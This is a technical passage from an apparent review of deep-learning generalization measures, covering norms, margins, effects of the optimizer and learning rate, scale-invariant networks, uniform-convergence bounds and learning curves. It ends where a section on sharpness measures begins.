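Each measure has a rationale. A small weight vector limits what a linear model can fit, however many weights it has, and the Frobenius norm extends this idea to networks. Distance from initialization leaves out the random starting values, which contain no information about the data. The product of spectral norms limits how strongly a network can amplify a small change in its input. Neyshabur and colleagues explain that the path norm equals the smallest product of layer norms (of a certain type) obtainable by multiplying a unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. The inverse margin is low when the network separates the classes clearly.

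A small network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two classes, A and B, illustrates the measures. The first input feeds the first hidden unit with weight 1, which feeds the score of class A with weight 3. The second input feeds the second hidden unit with weight 2, which feeds the score of class B with weight 1. All other weights are zero. The size of the weights is √(1 + 9 + 4 + 1) = √15, or about 3.9, if we leave out the constant $n$. The weights along the two routes multiply to 3 and 2, so the path norm is √(9 + 4), or about 3.6. The input (1, 0) scores 3 for A and 0 for B, and the input (0, 1) scores 0 for A and 2 for B. If these are the training examples, the smaller margin is 2.

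The table lists all the measures for this network and two altered copies, assuming the four weights started at 1. All three networks give the same answer to every input.

| Measure | Original | All weights doubled | First layer × 10, second layer ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 3.9 | 7.7 | 22.4 |
| Distance from initialization | 2.2 | 6.0 | 21.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 6 | 24 | 6 |
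| Path norm | 3.6 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Inverse margin | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Path norm over margin | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Only the path norm divided by the margin is the same in all three columns. Dividing the plain size of the weights by the margin would not make it the same, because doubling the weights of a two-layer network doubles their size but multiplies the scores by four. The product of spectral norms is also a loose bound on how much the network can stretch an input. The bound is a factor of 6, but no input is stretched by more than 3, because the strong direction of the first layer leads into the weak direction of the second. In a deep network, this slack multiplies from layer to layer.

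### Why the weights keep growing

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss of an example with margin $m$ is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. The two training examples above have margins of 3 and 2, so their average loss is 0.088. Doubling all the weights raises the margins to 12 and 8 and cuts the loss to 0.00017, without changing any prediction. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by enlarging the weights long after interpolation, and only infinite weights would bring the loss to zero. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that the norm at the end of training mostly indicates how far the optimization went. They called it "meaningless" to compare the raw norms that different optimizers reach.

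We can estimate how fast the weights grow from a case with one weight $w$ and one example whose margin equals $w$. Once $w$ is large, the loss and the size of its slope are both close to $e^{-w}$. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then adds about $\eta e^{-w}$ to the weight, so $w \approx \ln(\eta t)$ after $t$ steps. With a learning rate of 1, the weight reaches about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million.

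Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general version for linear classifiers. They assume that some straight boundary separates the classes, that the loss has an exponential tail like that of cross-entropy, that the steps are small enough and that there is no weight decay. The weight vector then follows

$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}}\,\ln t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t),$$

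where $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the solution of the support vector machine, so it defines the boundary farthest from the training examples. The reason is that the influence of each example on the gradient shrinks exponentially with its margin. As the weights grow, the examples nearest to the boundary come to outweigh all others and determine its direction.

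In one dataset, the nearest examples of one class lie at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and those of the other class are their mirror images through the origin. The max-margin solution is $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ = (0.5, 0.5). The growing part of the weights is about (3.5, 3.5) after a thousand steps and about (6.9, 6.9) after a million. Both vectors define the same diagonal boundary.

The decision boundary, however, converges slowly. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the error in the direction of the weights falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the scale and direction of the weights separately. Late in training, the norm rises while the direction still rotates slightly, and this rotation can lower the test error long after the training error reaches zero.

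Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization. The table shows how its last layer of weights changed over 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

| Epoch | Norm of the last layer | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
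| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The norm grew by about 7 for every tenfold increase in epochs, consistent with logarithmic growth. Between epochs 400 and 4,000 it rose by 36%, while the validation error fell by 0.2 percentage points, or 20 images if the validation set has the usual 10,000. The validation loss rose because the network also became more confident in its remaining mistakes. Within this run, a larger norm goes with a lower error, so choosing the stopping point with the smallest norm would select the network with the highest error in the table.

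### Two optimizers, one architecture

Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST using either SGD with momentum or Adam, both at a learning rate of 0.01. They continued training after interpolation and tracked the measures over time.

| | SGD with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | about epoch 27 | about epoch 114 |
| Path norm | near 500, then a slow decline | climbs from about 0.01 to 1 |
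| Path norm over margin | declines | climbs |
| Size of the weights, distance from initialization | flat after interpolation | keep growing |
| Distance from initialization in spectral norm | slight decline | slow rise |
| Inverse margin | drops early, then stays near a floor | the same, at a slightly higher level |

The test errors were on a comparable scale, but the path norms started about 50,000 times apart and moved in opposite directions. They still differed by a factor of hundreds when Adam's path norm stopped rising. With Adam's learning rate lowered to 0.001, the path norm instead fell quickly and then rose moderately after interpolation.

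Zhang and Louis suggest that the scores keep growing after interpolation, and that Adam amplifies this growth while SGD with momentum restrains it. Their curves only partly fit this explanation. If the scores were growing fast, the inverse margin would keep falling, and dividing the path norm by the margin would cancel most of the norm's growth. But the inverse margin stays near its floor, and the path norm climbs even after the division. Slow, logarithmic growth of the margin could still not be visible in such a plot. Some of the path norm's growth must come from weight changes that barely affect the scores, which ResNet-50's normalization layers allow.

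Zhang and Louis propose that a valid measure should not drift indefinitely once the training error has reached zero. This rule is too strict, because the learned function can keep changing after that point. A measure that stayed constant would miss the late improvement in grokking, and even the ordinary CIFAR-10 run above was still improving slightly. Drift after interpolation is a defect only if the test error stays flat, as it roughly did for ResNet-50.

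### The same function with weights 148 times larger

These comparisons leave room for doubt because the two optimizers produced different functions. Scale-invariant networks can remove this doubt, since their weights can be rescaled without changing the function.

Scaling all the weights of such a network up by the same factor does not change its loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector. By the Pythagorean theorem, each step of plain SGD without weight decay therefore makes the weight vector longer, even if the scores do not grow.

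Multiplying the weights by a constant $c$ also divides the gradient by $c$. Learning depends on the size of a step relative to the weights, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the squared norm of the weights. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) calls this ratio the effective learning rate. Very different settings can therefore train the same function. Suppose one team starts with another team's initial weights multiplied by 10, uses a learning rate 100 times larger and divides the weight decay by 100. A proof in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization* (2021) implies that, if both teams use the same batches, their networks compute the same function at every step, while the first team's weights stay ten times larger.

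Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, applied this idea to weight decay. Plain SGD with learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$ makes the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \rho\,\theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t), \qquad \rho = 1-\lambda\eta,$$

so weight decay multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1 at every step. Now define larger weights $\tilde\theta_t = \rho^{-t}\theta_t$, which undo all the shrinking so far. They compute the same function as $\theta_t$, because the network is scale-invariant. Dividing the update by $\rho^{t+1}$ gives

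$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = \tilde\theta_t - \eta\,\rho^{-t-1}\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The gradient at the small weights is $\rho^{-t}$ times the gradient at the large ones, so

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = \tilde\theta_t - \eta\,\rho^{-2t-1}\,\nabla L(\tilde\theta_t).$$

This is SGD without weight decay and with a learning rate that grows exponentially. Both runs go through exactly the same sequence of functions.

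With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, $\rho$ is 0.99995. After 100,000 steps, the learning rate of the run without weight decay has reached about 2,200, and its weight norm is 0.99995⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 148 times that of the run with weight decay. The product of spectral norms and the path norm multiply the growth of every layer, so with three trainable layers they are about 148³ ≈ 3.3 million times larger. The two networks make the same prediction on every image, so their test error is identical.

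Momentum speeds up the growth. Li and Arora show that $\alpha$ then replaces $\rho$, where $\alpha$ is the larger root of $x^2-(1+\gamma-\lambda\eta)x+\gamma=0$ and $\gamma$ now stands for the momentum factor. With the common value of 0.9, $\alpha$ is about 0.9995, and the weights grow 150-fold in 10,000 steps. Li and Arora tried the schedule on CIFAR-10 with a 32-layer residual network, freezing its last layer to make the network scale-invariant. In the first phase of training, they replaced weight decay with a learning rate that rose by 48% per epoch. Over 80 epochs, this multiplies the learning rate by about 4 × 10¹³ and the weights by 6.6 million. When they converted a whole standard schedule in this way, the run closely followed the original in training and test performance.

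Zhang and Louis generalized the equivalence to keep some weight decay, which changes over time, and to let the experimenter choose the growth factor $\alpha$ within certain limits. The matched run has a learning rate of $\eta\,\alpha^{-2t-1}$ and weights $\alpha^{-t}$ times as large as the original's. Without momentum, $\alpha$ can take any value from $\rho$ to just under 1. At $\rho$ the weight decay disappears and the result is Li and Arora's schedule, while values near 1 leave the original run almost unchanged. With momentum of 0.9, a second range of $\alpha$ allows much faster growth. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the weights grow tenfold every 22 steps.

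They tested the dial on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a fully connected network that had normalization after each hidden layer and a frozen last layer. They trained it using SGD with momentum. As they increased the growth, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, and the path norm did so with or without division by the margin. The test error stayed close to 10% throughout. This happened whether or not the original run used weight decay.

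Dividing by the margin cannot help, because the margin depends on the scores, which do not change. This failure is easy to repair by rescaling the weights in front of each normalization layer to a standard length before computing the measure. The choice of $\alpha$ then has no effect. Nobody needs a learning rate of 2,200 in practice either. The experiment is strong evidence against measures that skip the rescaling step, but not against norms in general.

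### Should a measure depend on the optimizer?

One objection to the stress tests is that optimizers change what a network learns, so a good measure should react to them. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) explains that when many solutions fit the training data, each optimization algorithm can favour a different one. Soudry and colleagues, for example, stretched one coordinate of their two-dimensional dataset by a factor of 20 and trained a linear classifier with gradient descent and with Adam. Both classified every training example correctly, but gradient descent approached the boundary with the largest margin, while Adam was still heading toward a different one after two million epochs.

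Such differences may matter for generalization. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) considers linear classifiers with more input dimensions than training examples. Infinitely many directions fit the data, and some of them generalize badly. Gradient descent moves towards the direction with the largest margin, and classical bounds guarantee that classifiers with large margins generalize well. An explanation of this kind depends on the optimizer. The thesis *Generalisation and optimisation in neural networks* also assumes that optimizer settings can affect generalization significantly.

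Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should detect changes in the function, but they object to measures that change a lot while the test error and predictions stay essentially fixed. They recommend comparing optimizers when their networks' predictions match, for example when each network first classifies all training examples correctly, or using the exponential schedule to change only the scale.

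The two recommendations are not equally strict. Networks that have just reached 100% training accuracy agree on the training images, but they may disagree on others. Two networks with a test error of 8% can give different answers on as many as 16% of the test images if their mistakes fall on different images. Zhang (2025), in *Towards a better understanding of generalization measures in deep learning*, lists optimizer swaps at steady test error alongside layer rescaling and equivalent schedules as changes that don't affect what the model computes. Rescaling and equivalent schedules do leave the function unchanged, but an optimizer swap may not. The ResNet-50 comparison and the CMS scores based on equal test error can therefore involve networks that compute somewhat different functions.

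The function found by Adam may well differ from the one found by SGD in ways that matter, such as its behaviour on altered images, but the path norm still fails as a generalization measure. Such a measure is supposed to track the error, so it should take similar values for two functions with similar errors, even if the functions differ in other ways. If the path norm is hundreds of times larger for one of them and the test errors are comparable, most of that difference is unrelated to the test error.

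Zhang and Louis report that trends still reversed when they tested measures that researchers had improved by normalizing them or by using the whole distribution of margins instead of one value. The path norm over the margin supports this finding. It was the only measure that survived every change to the tiny network, yet it moved in opposite directions under the two optimizers. However, it lacks the rescaling described above, an obvious repair for a network with normalization layers, so the results do not show how much of the difference between Adam and SGD would remain after rescaling.

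A fairer test of the objection is whether norm measures follow the generalization gap when a training setting does change it. *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with over 10,000 trained networks, on both ordinary and altered CIFAR-10 test images. As a family, norm and margin measures mostly correlated negatively with the gap. For Network-in-Network on ordinary images, many of them did well when only the weight decay changed, but most measures in every family made many errors when only the learning rate changed. A possible explanation is that weight decay acts directly on the size of the weights and usually narrows the gap too, while the learning rate affects the weights and the gap in separate ways, so the two may not change together.

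In Dziugaite and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, norm measures did better than the other families when the learning rate changed. Nakai and colleagues' fixed training length may again explain the difference, because a norm that reflects optimization progress will look worse when the networks have progressed unequally.

### What margins can still predict

The inverse margin was the most stable of the informative measures in the ResNet-50 runs, but it ranked networks poorly in the large comparison by Jiang and colleagues. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, studied when margins predict generalization. The margin here is how far an example must move, in the space of input images or of a hidden layer's activations, before the network changes its answer. Mouton found that in many cases a large margin does not correlate strongly with good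 performance on unseen data.

Unlike norms, input margins depend only on which class the network predicts at each point, so they stay the same when the scores grow after interpolation or when an exponential schedule inflates the weights. Their weakness is that the nearest point on the decision boundary is usually not a realistic image. It is often an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but that the network misclassifies.

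Two classifiers can have the same test error even though their ordinary input margins differ tenfold. Suppose real examples vary only along the first of two inputs, and the second is always zero. One classifier uses the score $x_1$, another uses $x_1 + 10x_2$, and both choose the class by the sign of the score, so they agree on every real example. For the example (5, 0), the first classifier's boundary is at distance 5. The second classifier's boundary is at distance 5/√101, or about 0.5, because a small change in the second input is enough to flip its answer.

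Mouton's remedy is to search for the boundary only along the principal components of the training images, the directions in which they vary most. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) also used these constrained margins. In the example, the search would follow only the first input and find a distance of 5 for both classifiers. On the tasks of the 2020 NeurIPS competition, constrained margins generally predicted generalization better than all other margin measures and also outperformed other recent measures.

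The evidence covers datasets of small images and networks of at most about a dozen layers, because margins for larger networks, such as residual networks, took too much computation. Constrained margins also depend on the principal components approximating well how real images vary, which is less plausible for large photographs than for small ones.

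## Norm and margin measures when the amount or difficulty of the data changes

A good measure should barely change when a new optimizer leaves the test error the same, but it should change when the amount or difficulty of the training data does. Test error falls when networks train on more examples and rises when they train on wrong labels, so the measure should fall as the number of training examples $n$ grows and rise as the data get harder.

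A measure should match the rate at which test error changes, as well as the direction. Test error often falls as a power of the training set size $n$. If it falls as $n^{-0.43}$, ten times as much data cuts it to 37% of its former value ($10^{-0.43} \approx 0.37$). A measure that only halves over the same range moves in the right direction but understates the improvement.

### Norms that grow with the training set

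Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST. They used SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1. To make networks trained on different amounts of data comparable, they stopped training when the network classified 99% of the training examples with a margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples $n$ increased, the test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, but the distance from initialization grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$ and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$.

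Many proven bounds contain both quantities. One that they computed is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{B\,d\sqrt{h}}{\gamma\sqrt{n}}\;\prod_{k=1}^{d}\|W_k\|_2\;\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{\|W_k-W_k^0\|_F^2}{\|W_k\|_2^2}},$$

where $B$ is the largest length of an input, $d$ the depth, $h$ the width and $\gamma$ the margin. The $\sqrt n$ in the denominator should make the bound fall. But the product of spectral norms grows in proportion to $n$, which turns $n^{-0.5}$ into $n^{0.5}$. The last factor adds to this. With five layers, the spectral norm of a typical layer grows roughly as $n^{0.2}$, so the distance relative to it also grows roughly as $n^{0.2}$. Together that gives $n^{0.7}$, and the measured growth was $n^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data made the bound almost five times larger while the test error fell by nearly two thirds.

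Nagarajan and Kolter repeated the measurement in other settings. A positive exponent means that the bounds grow with more data.

| Setting | Exponent of the bounds | Exponent of the test error |
|---|---|---|
| Width 1,024, batch size 1 | 0.68 | −0.43 |
| The same, with the median margin as $\gamma$ | 0.48 | −0.43 |
| Width 128 | 0.94 | – |
| Width 2,000 | 0.79 | – |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | −0.066 | −0.35 |
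| Batch size 32 | −0.23 | −0.44 |

The last row weakens the most striking part of the result, because few people train with a batch size of 1, and with a batch size of 32 the bounds do fall as the training set grows. They still fall too slowly, since a hundred times as much data would cut the test error to about 13% of its former value and the bounds only to about 35%. The bounds also fail to track test error when only the batch size changes. With 16,384 training examples, larger batches lowered the bounds by about two orders of magnitude while the test error rose slightly.

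Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that noise in the updates inflates the norms. Two networks that started from the same initial weights but trained on different samples of the data ended up far apart, and this distance grew with $n$ about as fast as the distance from initialization. Training on the same examples in a different order had a similar effect. Yet every network on the straight line between the two networks trained on different samples had the same test error, so much of the movement that increases the bounds has no effect on the error.

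Older bounds based on counting parameters at least fall as $n^{-0.5}$, close to the observed rate. Researchers replaced the parameter count with norms to make the bounds smaller, but the norms themselves depend on $n$.

### A classifier that generalizes under a vacuous bound

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to the technique behind these bounds, uniform convergence. Like the VC bounds, it limits the generalization gap for every classifier in a class at once. A smaller class gives a tighter bound. So they considered the smallest class possible, which contains only the classifiers that the training algorithm actually produces. A bound may also fail for a fraction $\delta$ of training sets, so they allowed that fraction to be left out. The tightest possible bound is then

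$$\epsilon_{\text{unif}}=\sup_{S\in\mathcal S_\delta}\;\sup_{h\in\mathcal H_\delta}\big|L(h)-\hat L_S(h)\big|,$$

where $\mathcal S_\delta$ contains the remaining training sets, $\mathcal H_\delta$ the classifiers trained on them, $L$ is the true error and $\hat L_S$ the error on the set $S$. The formula pairs every classifier with every remaining training set, including those it was not trained on.

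Their example is a linear classifier for two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has a signal part, $2y\mathbf u$, where $\mathbf u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. It also has a noise part, made up of $D$ independent normal random numbers with variance $32/D$, where $D$ is much larger than $n$. The weights start at zero, and training takes a single gradient step with learning rate 1. This sets the signal weights to $2n\mathbf u$ and the noise weights to the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

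The table covers a case with 1,000 training examples and a million noise dimensions. It shows how much each part contributes to the score of the correct class, so a positive total means a correct answer.

| Input | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| A new example | 4 | 0 on average, typically within 1 | almost always positive |
| A training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

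The signal contributes $2n\mathbf u\cdot 2\mathbf u = 4$ for every input. The weights also contain a copy of each training example's noise, which adds the noise's squared length, about 32, for that example. A new example's noise has no copy in the weights, so its contribution averages zero. The classifier gets only about four in 100,000 new examples wrong, but it misclassifies every training example if its noise is negated.

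Normal noise is symmetric, so the training set with reversed noise is exactly as probable as the original. Leaving out the troublesome sets therefore doesn't help. If the bound can exclude a quarter of all training sets, the original is excluded with probability at most 1/4, and so is its reversed version, so both remain at least half of the time. In at least one of these remaining pairs, the classifier trained on the original set must have a true error near zero and an error of 100% on the reversed set. The tightest bound is thus close to 100%, although the algorithm generalizes almost perfectly.

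As on MNIST, the norm of the weight vector in this example grows with the number of examples $n$, and is about $6\sqrt n$. A standard norm bound divides this norm by $\sqrt n$ and by the margin, which stays near 36, so the bound does not shrink as $n$ grows.

The error on the reversed set is far above the true error, so the large gap is in the harmless direction. The argument would not apply to a bound that limited only how far the true error could exceed the training error. But Nagarajan and Kolter consider it hard to make existing techniques one-sided in this way, and they argue that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which usually look one-sided, have the same problem.

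Nagarajan and Kolter also found the effect in a neural network. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to separate two classes of points in 1,000 dimensions, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. They used between 4,000 and 65,000 training points, and test error fell as $n^{-0.5}$, where $n$ is the number of training points. Then they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The new set has the same distribution as the old one, but the network misclassified all of it. They conjecture that SGD generally finds decision boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities around the training points, which ruin the bounds without affecting the test error.

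### What the theorem leaves possible

The sphere example turned out to have a narrower cause. The output of a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to its signals) scales with its input, so the network assigns a point and its counterpart on the other sphere to the same class. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann, 2021) analysed infinitely wide networks with a bias only at the output. If such a network outputs 1 at a training point on the inner sphere, the paper's formula gives an output of $1.1 - 0.1b$ at its counterpart, where $b$ grows with the size of the bias and the number of examples. The correct output there is negative, which happens once $b$ exceeds 11. With a larger bias or enough data, the network classifies all the counterparts correctly. Networks of ordinary width behaved the same way when the researchers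 increased the bias.

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the failure reflects a dataset in which only distance from the centre matters, and that it does not carry over directly to other data. Their conclusion undermines the evidence for the conjecture about deep networks but does not affect the linear theorem, which does not involve spheres or biases.

Other researchers accept the theorem and change the method. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a similar predictor that retains less of the training set's noise. They split the generalization gap into three parts: the difference between the true errors of the learned predictor and the surrogate, the surrogate's own gap, and the difference between their training errors. Only the surrogate's gap needs a uniform bound, but other techniques have to handle the other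 two parts. For linear regression, their surrogate is the solution that the same method would find if the labels contained no noise. They also found a surrogate for a problem modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's.

Another fix is to consider only predictors with zero training error. The reversed set then no longer causes a problem, because the classifier trained on the original set misclassifies it and is therefore excluded. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) proves, for one regression problem, that ordinary norm-based uniform convergence bounds cannot show any learning, while the restricted version shows that the error approaches the best possible value.

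Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended this to linear regression on normally distributed inputs in general. They bound the error of every predictor $w$ that fits the training data exactly and has length at most $B$:

$$L(w)\;\le\;(1+\text{small term})\;\frac{B^2\,\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n},$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the average squared length of an input. If the labels contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the shortest exact solution has to grow to fit it, and under their conditions the squared length grows roughly as $\sigma^2 n/\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$. Putting this into the bound gives $\sigma^2$, which is the error that no predictor can avoid. So the norm grows without limit and the bound is still right.

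A norm that rises with $n$ is therefore acceptable if the complete formula, including the division by $n$, follows the error. The formula of Koehler and colleagues does so for linear predictors with Gaussian inputs, but the bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter measured on MNIST did not. Nobody has shown that restricting the class in this way gives a useful bound for a deep network. Nagarajan notes that his negative results do not cover training with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

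### Learning curves under different training recipes

The MNIST results come from essentially one training recipe. Zhang and Louis compared recipes by training ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images and changing only the optimizer or the learning rate. Test error followed a similar curve each time, but the path norm did not.

| Recipe | Path norm | Change as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
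| SGD with momentum, learning rate 0.01 | starts near 10⁵ | falls steadily, faster than the test error |
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | near 0.1 | moves both up and down |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | starts between 10⁵ and 10⁶ | falls by four orders of magnitude |

Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove these differences. With SGD, for example, it lowered the curve about tenfold and left its shape much the same.

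Some of the fall is automatic because the path norm divides by $\sqrt n$. Going from 100 to 50,000 images lowers the measure by a factor of 22 even if the weights stay the same. In the last row, the remaining factor of about 450 must come from the weights. ResNet-50 has about 50 layers, and the path norm multiplies weights across them, so weights about 12% smaller in every layer would account for it.

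The path norm at least falls with more data, as it should, in two of the three recipes, including SGD. It shows no consistent trend with Adam at 0.01, so a researcher's conclusion would depend on which recipe they tried.

Other norm and margin measures changed shape too, on other networks and datasets, while the accuracy curves stayed close together.

| Measure | Network and data | One recipe | Another recipe |
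|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from initialization | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Adam at 0.001: flat, then a late collapse | Adam at 0.01: smooth fall |
| Distance from initialization | DenseNet-121, Fashion-MNIST | Adam at 0.01: falls, then rises | SGD at 0.01: steady fall |
| Distance from initialization, spectral norm | ResNet-50, Fashion-MNIST | Adam at 0.01: falls, then rises | SGD at 0.01: steady fall |
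| Distance from initialization, spectral norm | DenseNet-121, Fashion-MNIST | Adam at 0.001: falls, then rises sharply | Adam at 0.01: no reversal |
| Inverse margin | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Adam at 0.001: smooth fall | Adam at 0.01: stalls, then falls again |
| Inverse margin | Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | Adam at 0.01: bump after about 1,000 examples | SGD at 0.01: steady fall |

A measure that rises at the large end of the range of dataset sizes wrongly predicts that more data makes the network worse. A stall or bump in a curve that otherwise falls is a less serious fault, and the inverse margin shows only faults of this kind.

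The steady falls are also consistent with Nagarajan and Kolter's finding that distance from initialization grows with $n$. Zhang and Louis divide the distance by $\sqrt n$, so a distance that grows as $n^{0.4}$ would appear in their plots as a slow decline of $n^{-0.1}$. In the runs where the curve turns upwards, the undivided distance must be growing faster than $\sqrt n$.

### Wrong labels

Data can also become harder while their amount stays fixed. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, sorted into two classes instead of ten, and corrupted a growing share of the labels. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10⁴ and 10⁵ and fell steadily as they corrupted more labels. With a learning rate of 0.1, the path norm was close to zero and rose as they corrupted more labels.

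Only the second result is in the right direction for a generalization measure. Someone using the path norm to judge label quality would draw opposite conclusions from the two runs. A hundredfold change in the learning rate is large, but with Adam a tenfold change, from 0.01 to 0.001, was enough to reverse the trend.

### Why a norm's learning curve can change shape

Linear regression offers a possible explanation. As with the linear classifiers above, when there are more weights than training examples, the training method selects one of many exact solutions. The $\ell_p$ norm of a vector is $(\sum_i |w_i|^p)^{1/p}$. The exact solution with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm spreads weight over many inputs, while the one with the smallest $\ell_p$ norm for $p$ close to 1 concentrates it on a few. The norm used to measure the solution, $\ell_r$, can have a different exponent from the norm used to select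 it. *Closed-form $\ell_r$ norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) derives how the $\ell_r$ norm of the smallest-$\ell_p$ solution changes with the number of training examples $n$, for $p$ above 1 and up to 2 and for $r$ between 1 and $p$.

Their result has a threshold at $r = 2(p-1)$. With enough data, the $\ell_r$ norm levels off if $r$ is above the threshold. If $r$ is below it, the norm keeps growing as

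$$n^{\frac1r-\frac{1}{2(p-1)}}.$$

The theorem assumes independent, normally distributed inputs and a number of weights that grows in proportion to $n$.

A rough version of the argument shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose that only a few inputs matter and the rest are irrelevant. The correlation of a relevant input with the labels, summed over the training set, grows in proportion to $n$. For an irrelevant input, chance alone produces a sum of about $\sqrt n$. The solution with the smallest $\ell_p$ norm sets each weight roughly in proportion to this sum raised to the power $1/(p-1)$. Compared with a relevant weight, an irrelevant one therefore has a size of about $n^{-1/(2(p-1))}$. Each is tiny, but their number grows in proportion to $n$. Together they contribute

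$$\big(n\cdot n^{-\frac{r}{2(p-1)}}\big)^{1/r}=n^{\frac1r-\frac{1}{2(p-1)}}$$

to the $\ell_r$ norm. If the exponent is negative, their contribution dies out and only the relevant weights remain, so the norm levels off.

Take $r = 1.5$:

- **$p = 2$.** The threshold is 2, so $r$ lies below it. Irrelevant weights shrink as $n^{-1/2}$, and the norm grows as $n^{1/6}$, or by 47% for every tenfold increase in data.
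- **$p = 1.5$.** The threshold is 1, so $r$ lies above it. Irrelevant weights shrink as $1/n$, their total contribution falls as $n^{-1/3}$, and the norm levels off.

The same norm thus has two different learning curves, depending on which solution training reaches. Even for a single solution, one norm can level off while another keeps growing, so a statement about how "the norm" depends on the data is incomplete unless it specifies the norm's exponent.

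The levelling off starts only after a certain amount of data, which was around 1,400 examples in simulations with 50,000 weights, one relevant input, a little label noise and $p = 1.5$. Before that point the irrelevant weights dominate, and every norm grows roughly as $\sqrt n$ when the number of weights is fixed. With 50 relevant inputs, the levelling off started later.

Zhang and Louis then looked for the effect in models where training determines the solution. A diagonal linear network computes a linear function, but each of its effective weights is a product of trainable parameters. The scale of the initial parameters affects which solution gradient descent reaches. Small scales act like $p$ near 1 and large ones like $p$ near 2. After matching the scale to a value of $p$, they saw the same bends and plateaus. When the labels contained noise and the initial scale was small, the $\ell_{1.1}$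 norm rose over the whole range at a learning rate of 0.1, but at 0.001 it rose briefly and then settled towards a plateau. Without label noise, the learning rate made almost no difference.

This resembles the ResNet-50 curves, where the learning rate alone changed the shape. But Zhang and Louis present the link to deep networks only as an analogy, and one of its weaknesses is the size of the effect. In the theorem, norms level off or grow, and dividing a constant norm by $\sqrt n$ lowers it by a factor of 22 over the range of the experiment. That is far less than four orders of magnitude, so depth or the scale freedom of normalization layers probably plays a large part.

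The other weak point is that the theorem can explain why a norm's curve depends on which solution training tends to find, but not why the test error barely depends on it. In linear regression, changing $p$ changes how accurate the predictions are. With 5,000 examples and 50,000 inputs, only one of which matters, the smallest-$\ell_2$ solution recovers about a tenth of the true weight on average, and values of $p$ near 1 do much better. The ResNet-50 runs, by contrast, had similar test errors.

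Zhang and Louis propose testing the analogy by computing a family of norms, such as path norms with different exponents, on modern networks across a range of training set sizes. If the mechanism carries over, then for any one training recipe, norms with exponents on one side of some threshold should level off as the training set grows, while the others keep changing. A new optimizer or learning rate should shift that threshold. If all the norms of a network rise and fall together, the cause is more likely a drift in the overall scale of the weights.

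## Sharpness measures

A sharpness measure records how fast the training loss rises when a network's weights move, whereas a norm depends only on the weights themselves. The intuition behind sharpness measures is older than deep learning's current success. They ranked networks better than any other family in the large comparison by Jiang and colleagues, but they also have some of the best-documented failures.

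### Four definitions

The Hessian $H$ of the training loss $L$ is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to every pair of weights. At a minimum of $L$, the eigenvalues of $H$ are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. The top eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in any direction, and the trace is the sum of the curvatures along the perpendicular directions.

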